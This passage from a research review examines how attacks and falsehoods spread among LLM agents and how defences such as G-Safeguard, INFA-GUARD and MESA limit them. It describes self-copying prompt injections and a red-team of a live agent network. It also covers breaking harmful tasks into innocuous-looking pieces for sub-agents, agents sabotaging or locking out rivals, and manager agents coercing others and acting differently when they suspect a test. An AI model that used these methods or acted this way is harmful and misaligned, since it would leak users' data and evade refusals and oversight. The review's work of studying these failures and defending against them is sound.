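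Agents with no instructions to persuade can still pass on some influence, but usually much less than the original source has. These findings are correlations, and they do not hold in the runs with one persuader. In those runs, the number of messages an agent read did not consistently predict how its opinion changed, even though most agents moved toward the persuader's position. The title's claim that cascades "drive" persuasion goes further than this evidence supports.

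Agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages reversed a position outright, and 12.4% softened one, so someone reading the conversation would have missed much of the change in their positions.

### When a message includes an order to forward it

A false belief spreads when an agent finds it convincing enough to repeat, but a self-copying message spreads whenever an agent follows its instructions. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake one for the other. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding commands in an email, web page or document. If the commands include an order to pass them on, the agent's output carries the attack to the next agent without further action by the attacker.

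Self-copying messages are also more fragile in one respect. A false claim can survive rewording, but a set of commands may stop working if an agent leaves part of it out. If each agent obeys and copies the message correctly with probability q, the message gets through n agents in a one-way chain with probability

qⁿ

It gets through five agents 59% of the time when q is 0.9 and 17% of the time when q is 0.7.

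Spread is much faster when agents keep meeting new partners. If every carrier converts one new agent per round, the number of carriers doubles each round, and one carrier becomes about a million in 20 rounds. *Agent Smith* (2024) made this danger widely known by describing an "infectious jailbreak". In simulations of up to a million agents, an attacker compromises one agent with a single image, and the infection then spreads exponentially to almost all the others. The paper also derives a condition under which a defence is certain to contain the spread, but leaves open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

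Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied text messages meant to steal data, run scams, spread malware or manipulate content in simulated teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When agents could see the full conversation, self-copying messages usually succeeded more often than ordinary injected commands for every aim except data theft. The advantage was 13.9% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5.

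For data theft in teams of more than three, ordinary commands did slightly better than self-copying ones, probably because copying the message gave each agent another step to get wrong. Copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the conversation. Ordinary commands then rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying commands could spread further, but they succeeded about 20% less often than when agents saw all of it.

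Attacks failed for different reasons in the two models. GPT-4o, the more capable model, was better at ignoring them, while GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made a mistake. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the harmful task more accurately. The saboteurs in McAllister and colleagues' coding teams were also good at their harmful task.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the message reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 in a town of 20 and about 11 in a town of 50. Because agents talk in pairs, the number infected can at most double each turn, so infecting 10 agents takes at least four turns and infecting 50 takes at least six. Larger towns would therefore need fewer turns per agent even if the infection spread no more efficiently in them. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless infer greater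 efficiency in larger populations from this drop in turns per agent.

The message spread through the whole town only when the attack also made the agents' memory system rate it as important. Otherwise it soon died out.

### What happened on a live network?

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes attacks on a working platform with more than 100 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each agent acted for a person. The agents posted in a forum, voted on one another's posts, sent private messages and traded goods, and had built up weeks of history before the tests. This was still a controlled test, because the attackers were researchers and the platform was internal and sealed off from the outside world.

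Microsoft Research reports four kinds of failure.

- **Propagation:** One self-copying message reached all six agents in a test group. Each disclosed private data and chose the next recipient. The message then kept circulating for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, until the agents hit their limits on actions.
- **Amplification:** An attacker got one agent to post a false accusation about another, and encouraged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. The agent that made the accusation wrote 108 of the comments itself.
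- **Trust capture:** Three fake accounts made the same false claim and vouched for one another. Agents that tried to verify it asked the other fake accounts, and many then gave up private information. One even added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.
- **Invisibility:** An attacker used an unwitting agent to question another about its owner. The go-between wrote its own, friendlier questions, so nothing in them pointed to the attacker. The target disclosed medical details over five messages.

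These cases show that such failures can happen, but give little evidence of how often they do. Even if each agent had only a 61% chance of obeying a message, six in a row would obey about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The post also doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

Trust capture shows how repetition can be mistaken for independent evidence. Asking for confirmation doesn't help an agent if the same attacker controls everyone who answers. One agent objected that "a chorus is not a credential", and some others also recognised the deception.

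#### Would these attacks spread as well elsewhere?

Self-copying attacks would probably spread less easily in the real world than in experiments. *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested them on five models in an isolated system, predicts slower spread and fewer successes per step on real platforms, because these limit the format and length of messages and their moderation may remove part of an attack.

More capable models may help, but the evidence is unclear. Microsoft Research contrasts a simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected commands, with the live network, where even GPT-5 struggled. The two tests differed in both model and setting, so they can't show that the network itself made a resistant model vulnerable.

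Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Microsoft Research mentions that spam and scams flooded an early social network for agents soon after its launch, though many separate accounts can produce spam without any agent infecting another. *Colosseum* cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as relevant to collusion. The evaluation group METR investigated how the agents in that incident behaved and collaborated.

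#### Caution can spread too

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more careful without being specifically told to. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's data, but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the statement's wording when refusing attacks that had worked before.

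Microsoft Research believes the warning post made the network more resistant, but gives no success rates from before and after it. The test also had no comparison group without the post, so the agents may have learned from the earlier attacks instead. The false accusation was also a warning about suspicious behaviour and had spread through the same forum, so agents that learn to heed their peers' warnings would still need a way to tell which ones are true.

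## What limits the spread, and what does it cost?

A defence can cut off the bad agent, correct the agents it has misled, give its messages less weight, or check messages on the links where a falsehood would do the most damage. All of these can also hinder honest agents, and some have left a group worse off than having no defence.

### Finding the bad agent and cutting its links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that runs at the end of every round of conversation and works in four steps.

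1. A text-embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. G-Safeguard draws the conversation as a graph. Each point holds what one agent has said so far, and each arrow holds what one agent has sent to another.
3. A graph neural network, a model that makes predictions about the points of a graph, updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours. It then estimates the probability that the agent is under attack.
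4. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every agent that it flags. In the next round, a flagged agent can still read messages, but nobody reads what it writes.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations among groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, where they knew which agents were the attackers. They then tested it on five models and three kinds of attack: instructing an agent to argue for wrong answers, planting false records in its memory, and passing it harmful commands through its tools.

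The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or harmful responses after three rounds, first without G-Safeguard and then with it, averaged over the five models.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 48% → 29% | 48% → 31% | 55% → 30% | 54% → 29% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 37% → 16% | 33% → 16% | 36% → 15% | 43% → 15% |
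| Wrong answers, mathematics | 11% → 8% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% |
| False memories | 31% → 18% | 31% → 15% | 35% → 18% | 30% → 16% |
| Harmful tool commands | 37% → 28% | 41% → 29% | 40% → 21% | 32% → 22% |

On the common-sense questions, about 26% of responses were already wrong before the agents exchanged any messages. Measured against that baseline, G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread, and cutting links can do no more than that. In mathematics there was little spread to stop. The abstract's figure of over 40% recovered performance comes from the best individual cases, all with DeepSeek-V3. On average, G-Safeguard reduced wrong answers by about 22 percentage points on common sense and general knowledge.

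A defence that learns from known attacks can work less well with models other than the one that supplied its training conversations, as G-Safeguard did against tool attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, which supplied those conversations, G-Safeguard lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 34 percentage points. With the other four models the average was 7 points, partly because GPT-4o had little room to improve. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four communication structures, for example 25.0% against 16.7% in the star.

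Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard also needs at least one round of conversation before it can act, so some agents may already have accepted the falsehood. Cutting links can also break up the group. If the detector flags the hub of a star-shaped network, the outer agents no longer receive messages from anyone.

#### Detection without labelled attacks

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) needs no labelled examples because it looks for the agent that fits in least. A neural network compresses the conversation and then rebuilds it, which works best for messages and links that resemble the rest. The agent that the network rebuilds least accurately gets the highest anomaly score, and GUARDIAN removes it from later rounds. The network trains on earlier rounds of the same conversation.

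In one example, four agents could not agree on a mathematics problem. After the first round GUARDIAN removed the attacker, and after the second it removed an honest agent that had made a mistake. The remaining two agreed on the right answer. Removing agents also saves money, and GUARDIAN made fewer calls to the model than any method it was compared with.

When one of four agents was malicious, GUARDIAN's accuracy across three models and three question sets averaged 17 points higher than an undefended debate's, but only 3 points higher than that of DyLAN, an existing framework with no added defence. Each set had 100 questions, so differences of a point or two between these methods could be chance. The Challenger and Inspector, the remedies from MAS-Resilience, scored below the undefended debate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

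GUARDIAN's advantage shrank in larger groups. In a mathematics test where errors arose without an attacker, it beat the undefended debate by 27 points with three agents but by only 8 points with seven. GUARDIAN's own accuracy fell from 55.1% to 45.5%, although the paper describes its performance as consistent across group sizes.

### What does a false alarm cost?

Suppose a group of 20 agents has one bad member. A detector catches a bad agent 90% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 10% of the time. On average, it flags 0.9 bad agents and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 honest ones, so the share of flagged agents that are honest is

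1.9 / (0.9 + 1.9) ≈ 68%

About two in three agents that the detector cuts off have done nothing wrong. Most flags would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.9/19, or about 4.7%.

The same detector looks much better in a small group. Only 31% of the agents it flags are honest when one agent in five is bad, compared with 92% when one in 100 is bad. Most experiments on these defences used fewer than ten agents, so they provide little evidence of how many honest agents a detector would silence in a large system.

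A detector can also have high accuracy while missing attackers. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in role-playing teams built on CAMEL. If accuracy here means the share of all agents classified correctly, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 87.5% in a group of eight with one attacker.

False alarms are also likely to fall more often on honest agents that disagree with the group. An agent that is right when the others are wrong behaves like an attacker, because both say something the others don't and keep defending it. This is a particular danger for GUARDIAN, which looks for agents that differ from the rest. When the minority is right, as it sometimes was in debates run by He and colleagues, removing the dissenter makes the group agree on the wrong answer, and nothing in the later conversation would reveal the mistake.

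*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that shows how much each word contributed to an agent's score. This explanation could help a person spot when a dissenting agent has been wrongly flagged, but it protects the agent only if someone reads it before the system acts on the flag.

### Correcting infected agents instead of removing them

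A detector that sorts agents only into good and bad will mishandle an infected agent, meaning a good agent that has picked up a falsehood from an attacker. Counting it as good lets the falsehood keep spreading after the attacker is gone, while counting it as bad removes a member that only needed correcting. Zhou and colleagues designed INFA-GUARD to distinguish attackers, infected agents and good agents.

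Changes in an agent's messages can reveal that it is infected. INFA-GUARD therefore uses the agent's latest message, how much it has changed since the previous round, and the average of all the agent's messages so far. From these, a graph neural network separately estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

It also uses the fact that an agent can only catch a falsehood from a neighbour. During training, the network receives a penalty for calling an agent infected when none of its neighbours looks suspicious:

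penalty = p × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here p is the agent's estimated probability of infection, a is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and b is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. If p is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If a rises to 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

INFA-GUARD then replaces each attacker with a copy of the honest agent it rates least suspicious. It leaves the links between agents in place and keeps the infected agents, but uses a language model to remove the harmful content from their messages.

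The next table gives the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds in random networks.

| Model and attack | No defence | Inspector | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, common sense | 59.3% | 26.9% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, false memories | 38.3% | 25.5% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool commands | 67.5% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, common sense | 79.3% | 76.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
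| Qwen3-235B, false memories | 44.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, tool commands | 14.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 3.7% |

INFA-GUARD lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points across all ten combinations of model and test, but on general knowledge and mathematics it was never more than 3 points better than G-Safeguard. Another defence, AgentSafe, did better than INFA-GUARD on tool commands with Qwen3, lowering the rate to 0.3%, despite the paper's claim that INFA-GUARD had the lowest rate in every scenario.

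INFA-GUARD gave the models only 7.2% more text to read and 9.3% more to write. It also worked in larger groups without retraining, reducing the rate from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50 agents. Like G-Safeguard, it needs labelled attacks to learn from and one round of conversation before it can act.

Replacing an agent has its own risks. The replacement is a copy of an honest agent, with the same role, memory and tools, which does little harm when all the agents are answering the same question. But in a software team, replacing the only coder with a copy of the tester would leave nobody to write the program. And if INFA-GUARD mistakes a correct dissenter for an attacker, the replacement will probably add a vote to the incorrect majority.

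#### Can a model check its own copies?

The Inspector and INFA-GUARD's correction step both rely on a language model to recognise bad content. If the checker runs on the same model as the agents, an argument that misleads the agents may also get past the checker. Suppose an agent accepts 40% of false claims and a checker misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 16% of false claims get past both, but if they miss the same claims, 40% get through, as many as without a checker.

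The Inspector's results on common sense look like examples of both cases, since it cut the rate by 32 points with GPT-4o-mini but by only 3 points with Qwen3. If the Inspector ran on the same model as the team, as in most such systems, the attackers' arguments may have misled Qwen3 both as a team member and as the Inspector. A checker built on a different model should do better, though different models also make some of the same errors.

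### Giving unreliable agents less weight

Agents can also stay connected but trust one another to different degrees. The opinion model that Abedini and colleagues use doesn't include a way to work out which agents to trust, so they had the system's owner test the agents on questions with known answers.

In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten such questions before the real work begins. The owner looks only at the first answer, which the agent gives before reading anyone else's, and sets the weight of agent j to

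wⱼ = (share of warm-up answers that were right)²

Squaring each agent's accuracy widens the gap between good and bad agents. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.64, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 0.16. The system prints the weight beside each message and instructs the reader to add up the weights behind each answer instead of just counting agents.

The second version has no warm-up. Every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner checks a random 20% of the real questions. After each check, the agent's weight moves part of the way up if it was right or down if it was wrong. The adjustment also carries over some of the previous change, so one answer doesn't swing the weight too far. A third version uses the warm-up first, then the random checks.

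Abedini and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, which answers honestly during the warm-up and then starts lying. The figures are the share of cases in which an honest agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the star and the complete graph.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
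| Always lies, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always lies, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, warm-up and random checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against an attacker that always lied. Against the adaptive attacker it backfired, because the system then directed honest agents to trust the liar. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% without a defence to 95% with this one.

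The combined version undid most of the damage from an adaptive attacker, and Abedini and colleagues conclude that it holds up. For three of the five models, though, the attacker still did better than against a group with no defence. The test was hard because the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. Random checks alone give an attacker no warm-up to exploit, but one that lies about a single topic could pass nearly all of them.

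Trust weights may also help least when the attacker is at the hub of a star, the most dangerous position, because in the opinion model they make no difference there. A printed warning could still persuade the outer agents to keep their own answers, but the averages in the table don't show whether it did.

Honest agents can also resist attacks better without any scores. When Abedini and colleagues prompted them to be more persuasive and more stubborn, attacks generally succeeded less often, although Ministral, the smallest model, improved only slightly. However, these prompts may also keep the group from reaching agreement.

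### Changing the structure, or guarding part of it

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the links between agents while they work. It calculates a risk score for each agent and estimates how easily an attack would spread through each link. It then cuts the riskiest links and isolates whole groups of compromised agents. It reduced toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o, and the agents still succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks.

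Toxicity is a narrow measure of spread because it misses politely worded falsehoods. In *NetSafe*, false facts spread between agents, but openly harmful content hardly did. A communication structure that protects one model may make another more vulnerable. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, teams running on Qwen3-VL completed harmful tasks most often when connected in a star, while teams running on Llama 70B did so in a mesh.

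The alternative is to keep the communication structure and guard selected parts of it. *MAS-Shield* (2025) checks the most critical agents first, and reports a 92.5% recovery rate with over 70% less auditing overhead than existing defences. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the links between agents, without having seen an attack.

MESA scores each link on eight features. Six describe its place in the graph, such as how many of the shortest routes use it and whether there is a way round it. The other two come from trial runs on ordinary tasks, and measure how much accuracy the team loses when the link disappears or when its messages contain only filler. MESA ranks the links on each feature, scales the ranks from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest), and takes the average:

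score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

The main test used a customer-service team of specialist agents that decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs. Each agent saw only the records it needed for its role. Li and colleagues corrupted the messages on one link at a time and recorded which corruptions led to a wrong decision.

The top 10% of links in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random 10% and 39.6% for the best possible choice. Ranking links by the six graph features alone captured only 16.9%. Knowing which agents talk to each other therefore did little to identify the dangerous links until the researchers added information about what the team relied on.

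#### What does it cost to check messages?

Li and colleagues then put a real detector on some of the links. It checks whether the claims in a message agree with the receiver's other evidence, and replaces the message with a neutral placeholder if they don't.

| Links checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top 20% in MESA's ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
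| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Checking every link stopped only slightly more attacks than checking the top fifth, and it blocked more good messages. Even with every link checked, two thirds of the attacks got through, so the detector was the main limitation.

MESA's choice of links cost more accuracy than a random choice, presumably because a link that can carry a damaging lie usually carries important facts too. Whether that is worth it depends on how common attacks are. Let a be the share of tasks that face an attack which would otherwise succeed, and k the harm from such an attack compared with an ordinary failure. MESA's choice is better than a random one if

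18.2 × a × k > 4.1 × (1 − a)

If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the stronger protection is worthwhile only if more than 18% of tasks face such an attack. If an attack does ten times as much harm as the other kind of failure, that threshold falls to 2.2%. A company that handles refunds might reasonably prefer the lighter protection, while one whose agents can move large sums might not.

The ranking is also useful to attackers. In a test on sparse networks, the defender guarded two links and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker targeted the top-ranked links, but 58.3% of the time when it knew which two links were guarded and avoided them. When the defender chose its two links at random from the top four, the informed attacker's success rate fell to 47.8%, while that of the attacker targeting the top-ranked links rose to 12.8%.

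MESA helps most when each agent holds information that no other agent has. When agents share the same information, as in a debate, they can often correct a corrupted message themselves, and there are fewer critical links to find. The benefit was also small when attackers could use only the links they might realistically reach, such as through a customer's message or a database entry. Guarding the most important of these links reduced attack success from 16.3% to 10.4% in a star-shaped team, but made no measurable difference in a ring or a complete graph, where only about 4% of such attacks succeeded even without guarding.

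## What must a test of group safety measure that tests of single agents miss?

If each of ten agents fails in 5% of runs, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails in a given run is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A developer whose agent behaves well in 95% of solo tests may therefore still see a failure in two out of five group runs. Real groups can do better or worse than this.

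Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If ten copies all fail on the same 5% of tasks, at least one agent fails in only 5% of runs, but all ten fail together in those runs. This is much worse for a group that relies on voting, because six or more agents fail in 5% of runs, compared with about three runs per million if their failures were independent.

Copies of an agent can behave very similarly. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system of limited capacity with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report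 for the Australian government, point out that a flaw repeated in every copy has no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees.

A group can also do better than the calculation suggests when one member catches another's mistakes, as the fixer did in McAllister and colleagues' coding teams. It can do worse when one failure leads to others, or when the group carries out a harmful request that each member would have refused if given all of it.

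### Can a team do what a single agent refuses?

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* gives the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams running on the same model. The attacker is an ordinary user typing these requests, so no agent has a malicious persona and nobody tampers with the messages. The requests come from three collections: 100 browser tasks (BrowserART), 44 desktop tasks (OS-Harm) and 160 requests for malicious code (RedCode-Gen). The paper also measures performance on 42 ordinary browser tasks and 50 ordinary tasks in each of the other two environments.

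The comparison covered 13 configurations. One is a single agent. Three pair a coordinator with one executor, which receives a general goal, a detailed plan or one action at a time. Three more give a coordinator two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. Two join four specialists in a chain or a mesh, without a coordinator. The remaining four change what the agents in a star or a mesh can remember.

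Each run ends with the system refusing while planning, refusing after an agent has delegated the work, taking some harmful action without finishing, or completing the harmful task. These are the results for GPT-4o on the browser tasks.

| Configuration | Refused in planning | Refused in execution | Partly harmful | Harmful task completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
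| Coordinator and executor, general goal | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Coordinator and executor, detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 92.9% |
| Coordinator and executor, one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 97.6% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |

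Teams with specialists completed about three to four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. They also did slightly better on ordinary tasks, so a test of ability would not have revealed the problem. In one case, the single agent refused to send a phishing email, but a team with four specialists sent it in four steps. Each specialist saw only the coordinator's instruction, such as to fill in one field, not the user's request.

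The paper attributes the increase to this splitting of the task, which explains why the specialists seldom refused. But the coordinator saw the whole request and still refused much less often than the single agent, while coordinators with one executor refused more often than the single agent. Something about directing specialists, or the prompt that describes that job, must therefore also have mattered.

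A hacking group has used the same weakness in a real espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking parts for other Claude agents to carry out.

Recording the stages also helps compare the teams that had only one executor with the single agent. These teams completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 10% for the single agent, but with 100 tasks a gap that small could be chance. The difference is clearer after counting partly harmful runs too. The single agent did something harmful in 24% of runs, compared with 6% for the team given a general goal and 7% for the team given a detailed plan.

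On the coding tasks, every team completed more harmful requests than the single agent. The single agent completed 9.4%, teams with one executor completed 14.4% to 25.0%, and teams with specialists completed 17.5% to 25.6%. Coordinators with two or three specialists refused about 14% of requests during planning, and the specialists then refused another 36% to 39%. A test that recorded only the coordinator's decision would have missed most of the refusals.

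#### When low harm means low ability

On the desktop tasks, GPT-4o completed at most 9.1% of harmful requests in any of these coordinator-led teams. This is weak evidence of safety, because it also completed only one of the 50 ordinary desktop tasks when working alone and none in any team. It may have failed at the harmful requests because it couldn't operate the computer well enough. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary tasks were often harder than the harmful ones.

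GPT-5.4, a more capable model, completed 42% of the ordinary desktop tasks and 11.4% of the harmful ones when it worked alone. A team with a coordinator and four specialists completed 22% and 6.8%. The team refused 81.8% of harmful requests, almost the same as the single agent's 79.5%, so it probably did less harm because it worked less well, not because it was more cautious. It also completed only two fewer of the 44 harmful tasks than the single agent did.

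#### The structure and the model

The next table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that each model completed alone and in three structures with four specialists.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
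| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

The star was clearly the riskiest structure for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, but the mesh ranked last with Llama 70B by only one task in 100. The models with stronger safety training completed so few tasks that their rankings mean little.

GPT-5.4's results at each stage are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that well-aligned models resist the effect of splitting the work. When a coordinator passed GPT-5.4's executor a detailed plan for the browser tasks, refusals in planning fell from 93% to 61%, and the share of runs with at least some harmful action rose from 3% to 28%. Nearly all of those runs stopped before completing the task, so the completion rate hardly changed, and it never exceeded 3% in any configuration. On the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 15.9% under the same arrangement.

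The structures being compared also differ in more than their pattern of links. The star has five agents, including a coordinator, while the chain and the mesh have four agents and no coordinator. Which agents see the user's goal also depends on the structure. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter could keep the star and show every specialist the original request.

That version may also be closer to current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that when a customer-service system passes a query to a specialist agent, it usually includes the whole original context.

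#### Does shared memory help?

Seeing everything their colleagues have done might help agents recognise a harmful plan or carry it out. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful tasks completed changed as follows.

| Environment and structure | Private memory | Own earlier reasoning added | All agents' history shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
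| Code, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

The paper counts one of the six combinations as better (the mesh on code), two as worse and three as unchanged. None of the changes is large enough to rule out chance. The rise in the desktop mesh, which the paper calls the clearest negative effect, is one extra task at each step. With Llama 70B in a star, harmful completion in the browser rose from 35% to 45% when memory was shared, but even a gap of ten tasks in 100 could be due to chance.

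In the browser mesh, sharing memory raised completion of ordinary tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%, while harmful completion barely changed. That is a good reason to share memory there, and a developer who looked only at the harm figures would miss it.

Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Language models classified the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the mistakes they found. The researchers then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of the classifications. They corrected those too, but if the unchecked logs contain mistakes at a similar rate, scoring errors could account for some of the smaller differences in these tables.

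### Which failures depend on the group?

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which contact between agents can contribute to a failure.

- An **inherited** effect stays much the same when the contact is removed, as when copies of a model all lack the same fact.
- An **interaction-amplified** effect can occur without contact, but contact makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. The specialists' higher rate of harm in the browser is an example.
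- A **composition-induced** effect appears only when agents or steps are combined. Two pieces of text may each be harmless, for example, but form a harmful instruction when an agent reads them together.
- A **structurally multi-agent** effect concerns something that exists only between agents, such as collusion or a rigged vote.

The interaction counterfactual separates the first three. Let p₁ be the failure rate when the agents are in contact, and p₀ the rate in the comparison run without contact. The effect of the contact is

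Δ = p₁ − p₀

If Δ is close to zero, the failure is inherited. If both rates are above zero and p₁ is higher, contact amplified the failure. If p₀ is zero and p₁ is not, the failure is composition-induced. A tester can never be sure that p₀ is exactly zero, since a failure that doesn't occur in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

A negative Δ means that contact made the group safer, which Yang and colleagues note can happen.

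#### When there is no single-agent version

The fourth kind needs a different comparison, because removing the relation also removes what the test is meant to measure. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some disabled the other agents' accounts or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes.

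This conflict could not have arisen with a single agent. A useful comparison would keep all three agents but give them the same target language, to separate the effect of the conflicting instructions from the ordinary mistakes agents make in a shared workspace.

Over 120 runs per model, 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A test that measured only the final outcome would count these runs as peaceful.

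A test can also vary the relation between agents by changing which one has authority over the other. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a study from August 2026, put models from several developers in charge of a task that another agent refused to do. Describing the model as the other agent's manager, instead of its peer, produced high levels of coercion in all the models except Anthropic's. It also made the models more likely to recognise that they were in a test. Authority therefore seems to matter, but some of the change could come from the models behaving differently when they suspect a test.

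#### How often do researchers make the comparison?

Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their collection that mainly evaluated group security. In 21 of them, at least one failure could also have occurred with a single agent, but only six included a matching single-agent run. The other 15 could show that an attack worked on a group, but not that the group made it worse.

In the audit, 36 works studied at least one effect that has no single-agent version. Some works belong to both counts. Only 12 of the 36 changed the relation they were studying, for example by removing links or comparing coordination rules. The other 24 used a different comparison, or none that clearly addressed the relation.

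Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, but they used different units and definitions of success. If a falsehood infects one of five honest agents in half of all runs, the rate is 50% per run but 10% per honest agent. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit and the event each time, as in "per-run" or "per-message" success.

Detailed records don't establish the cause either. Twenty of the 44 works analysed complete traces of what the agents did, but only one of these reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A trace may show that one agent received a false claim and that another later made a bad decision, without showing that the first event led to the second. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected step changed or left out.

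### How would a better test work?

Suppose a company has six agents that buy equipment: a coordinator, two researchers, an accountant, a buyer that can place orders, and a checker. The company wants to know what happens if one agent receives the false claim that a supplier's product has passed its safety tests. The table sets out five kinds of run, with invented figures.

| Run | Set-up | Unsafe orders |
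|---|---|---|
| A | One agent with all the tools, no false claim | 2% |
| B | One agent with all the tools, given the false claim | 30% |
| C | Six agents, no false claim | 3% |
| D | Six agents, one given the false claim, but its messages replaced with those it wrote in run C | 4% |
| E | Six agents, one given the false claim, all messages delivered | 22% |

Contact raised the rate of unsafe orders from 4% in run D to 22% in run E. The team in run E was still safer than the single agent that received the same claim in run B, which had a rate of 30%. Comparing only runs B and E would show the team's advantage but miss the effect of contact, while comparing only D and E would do the reverse.

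Replacing the messages in run D keeps the team working. If the tester cut all the links, the buyer would have nothing to buy, so the absence of unsafe orders would be uninformative. In a debate, the tester can instead have the agents answer the question separately, with the same number of attempts and about the same amount of text to write.

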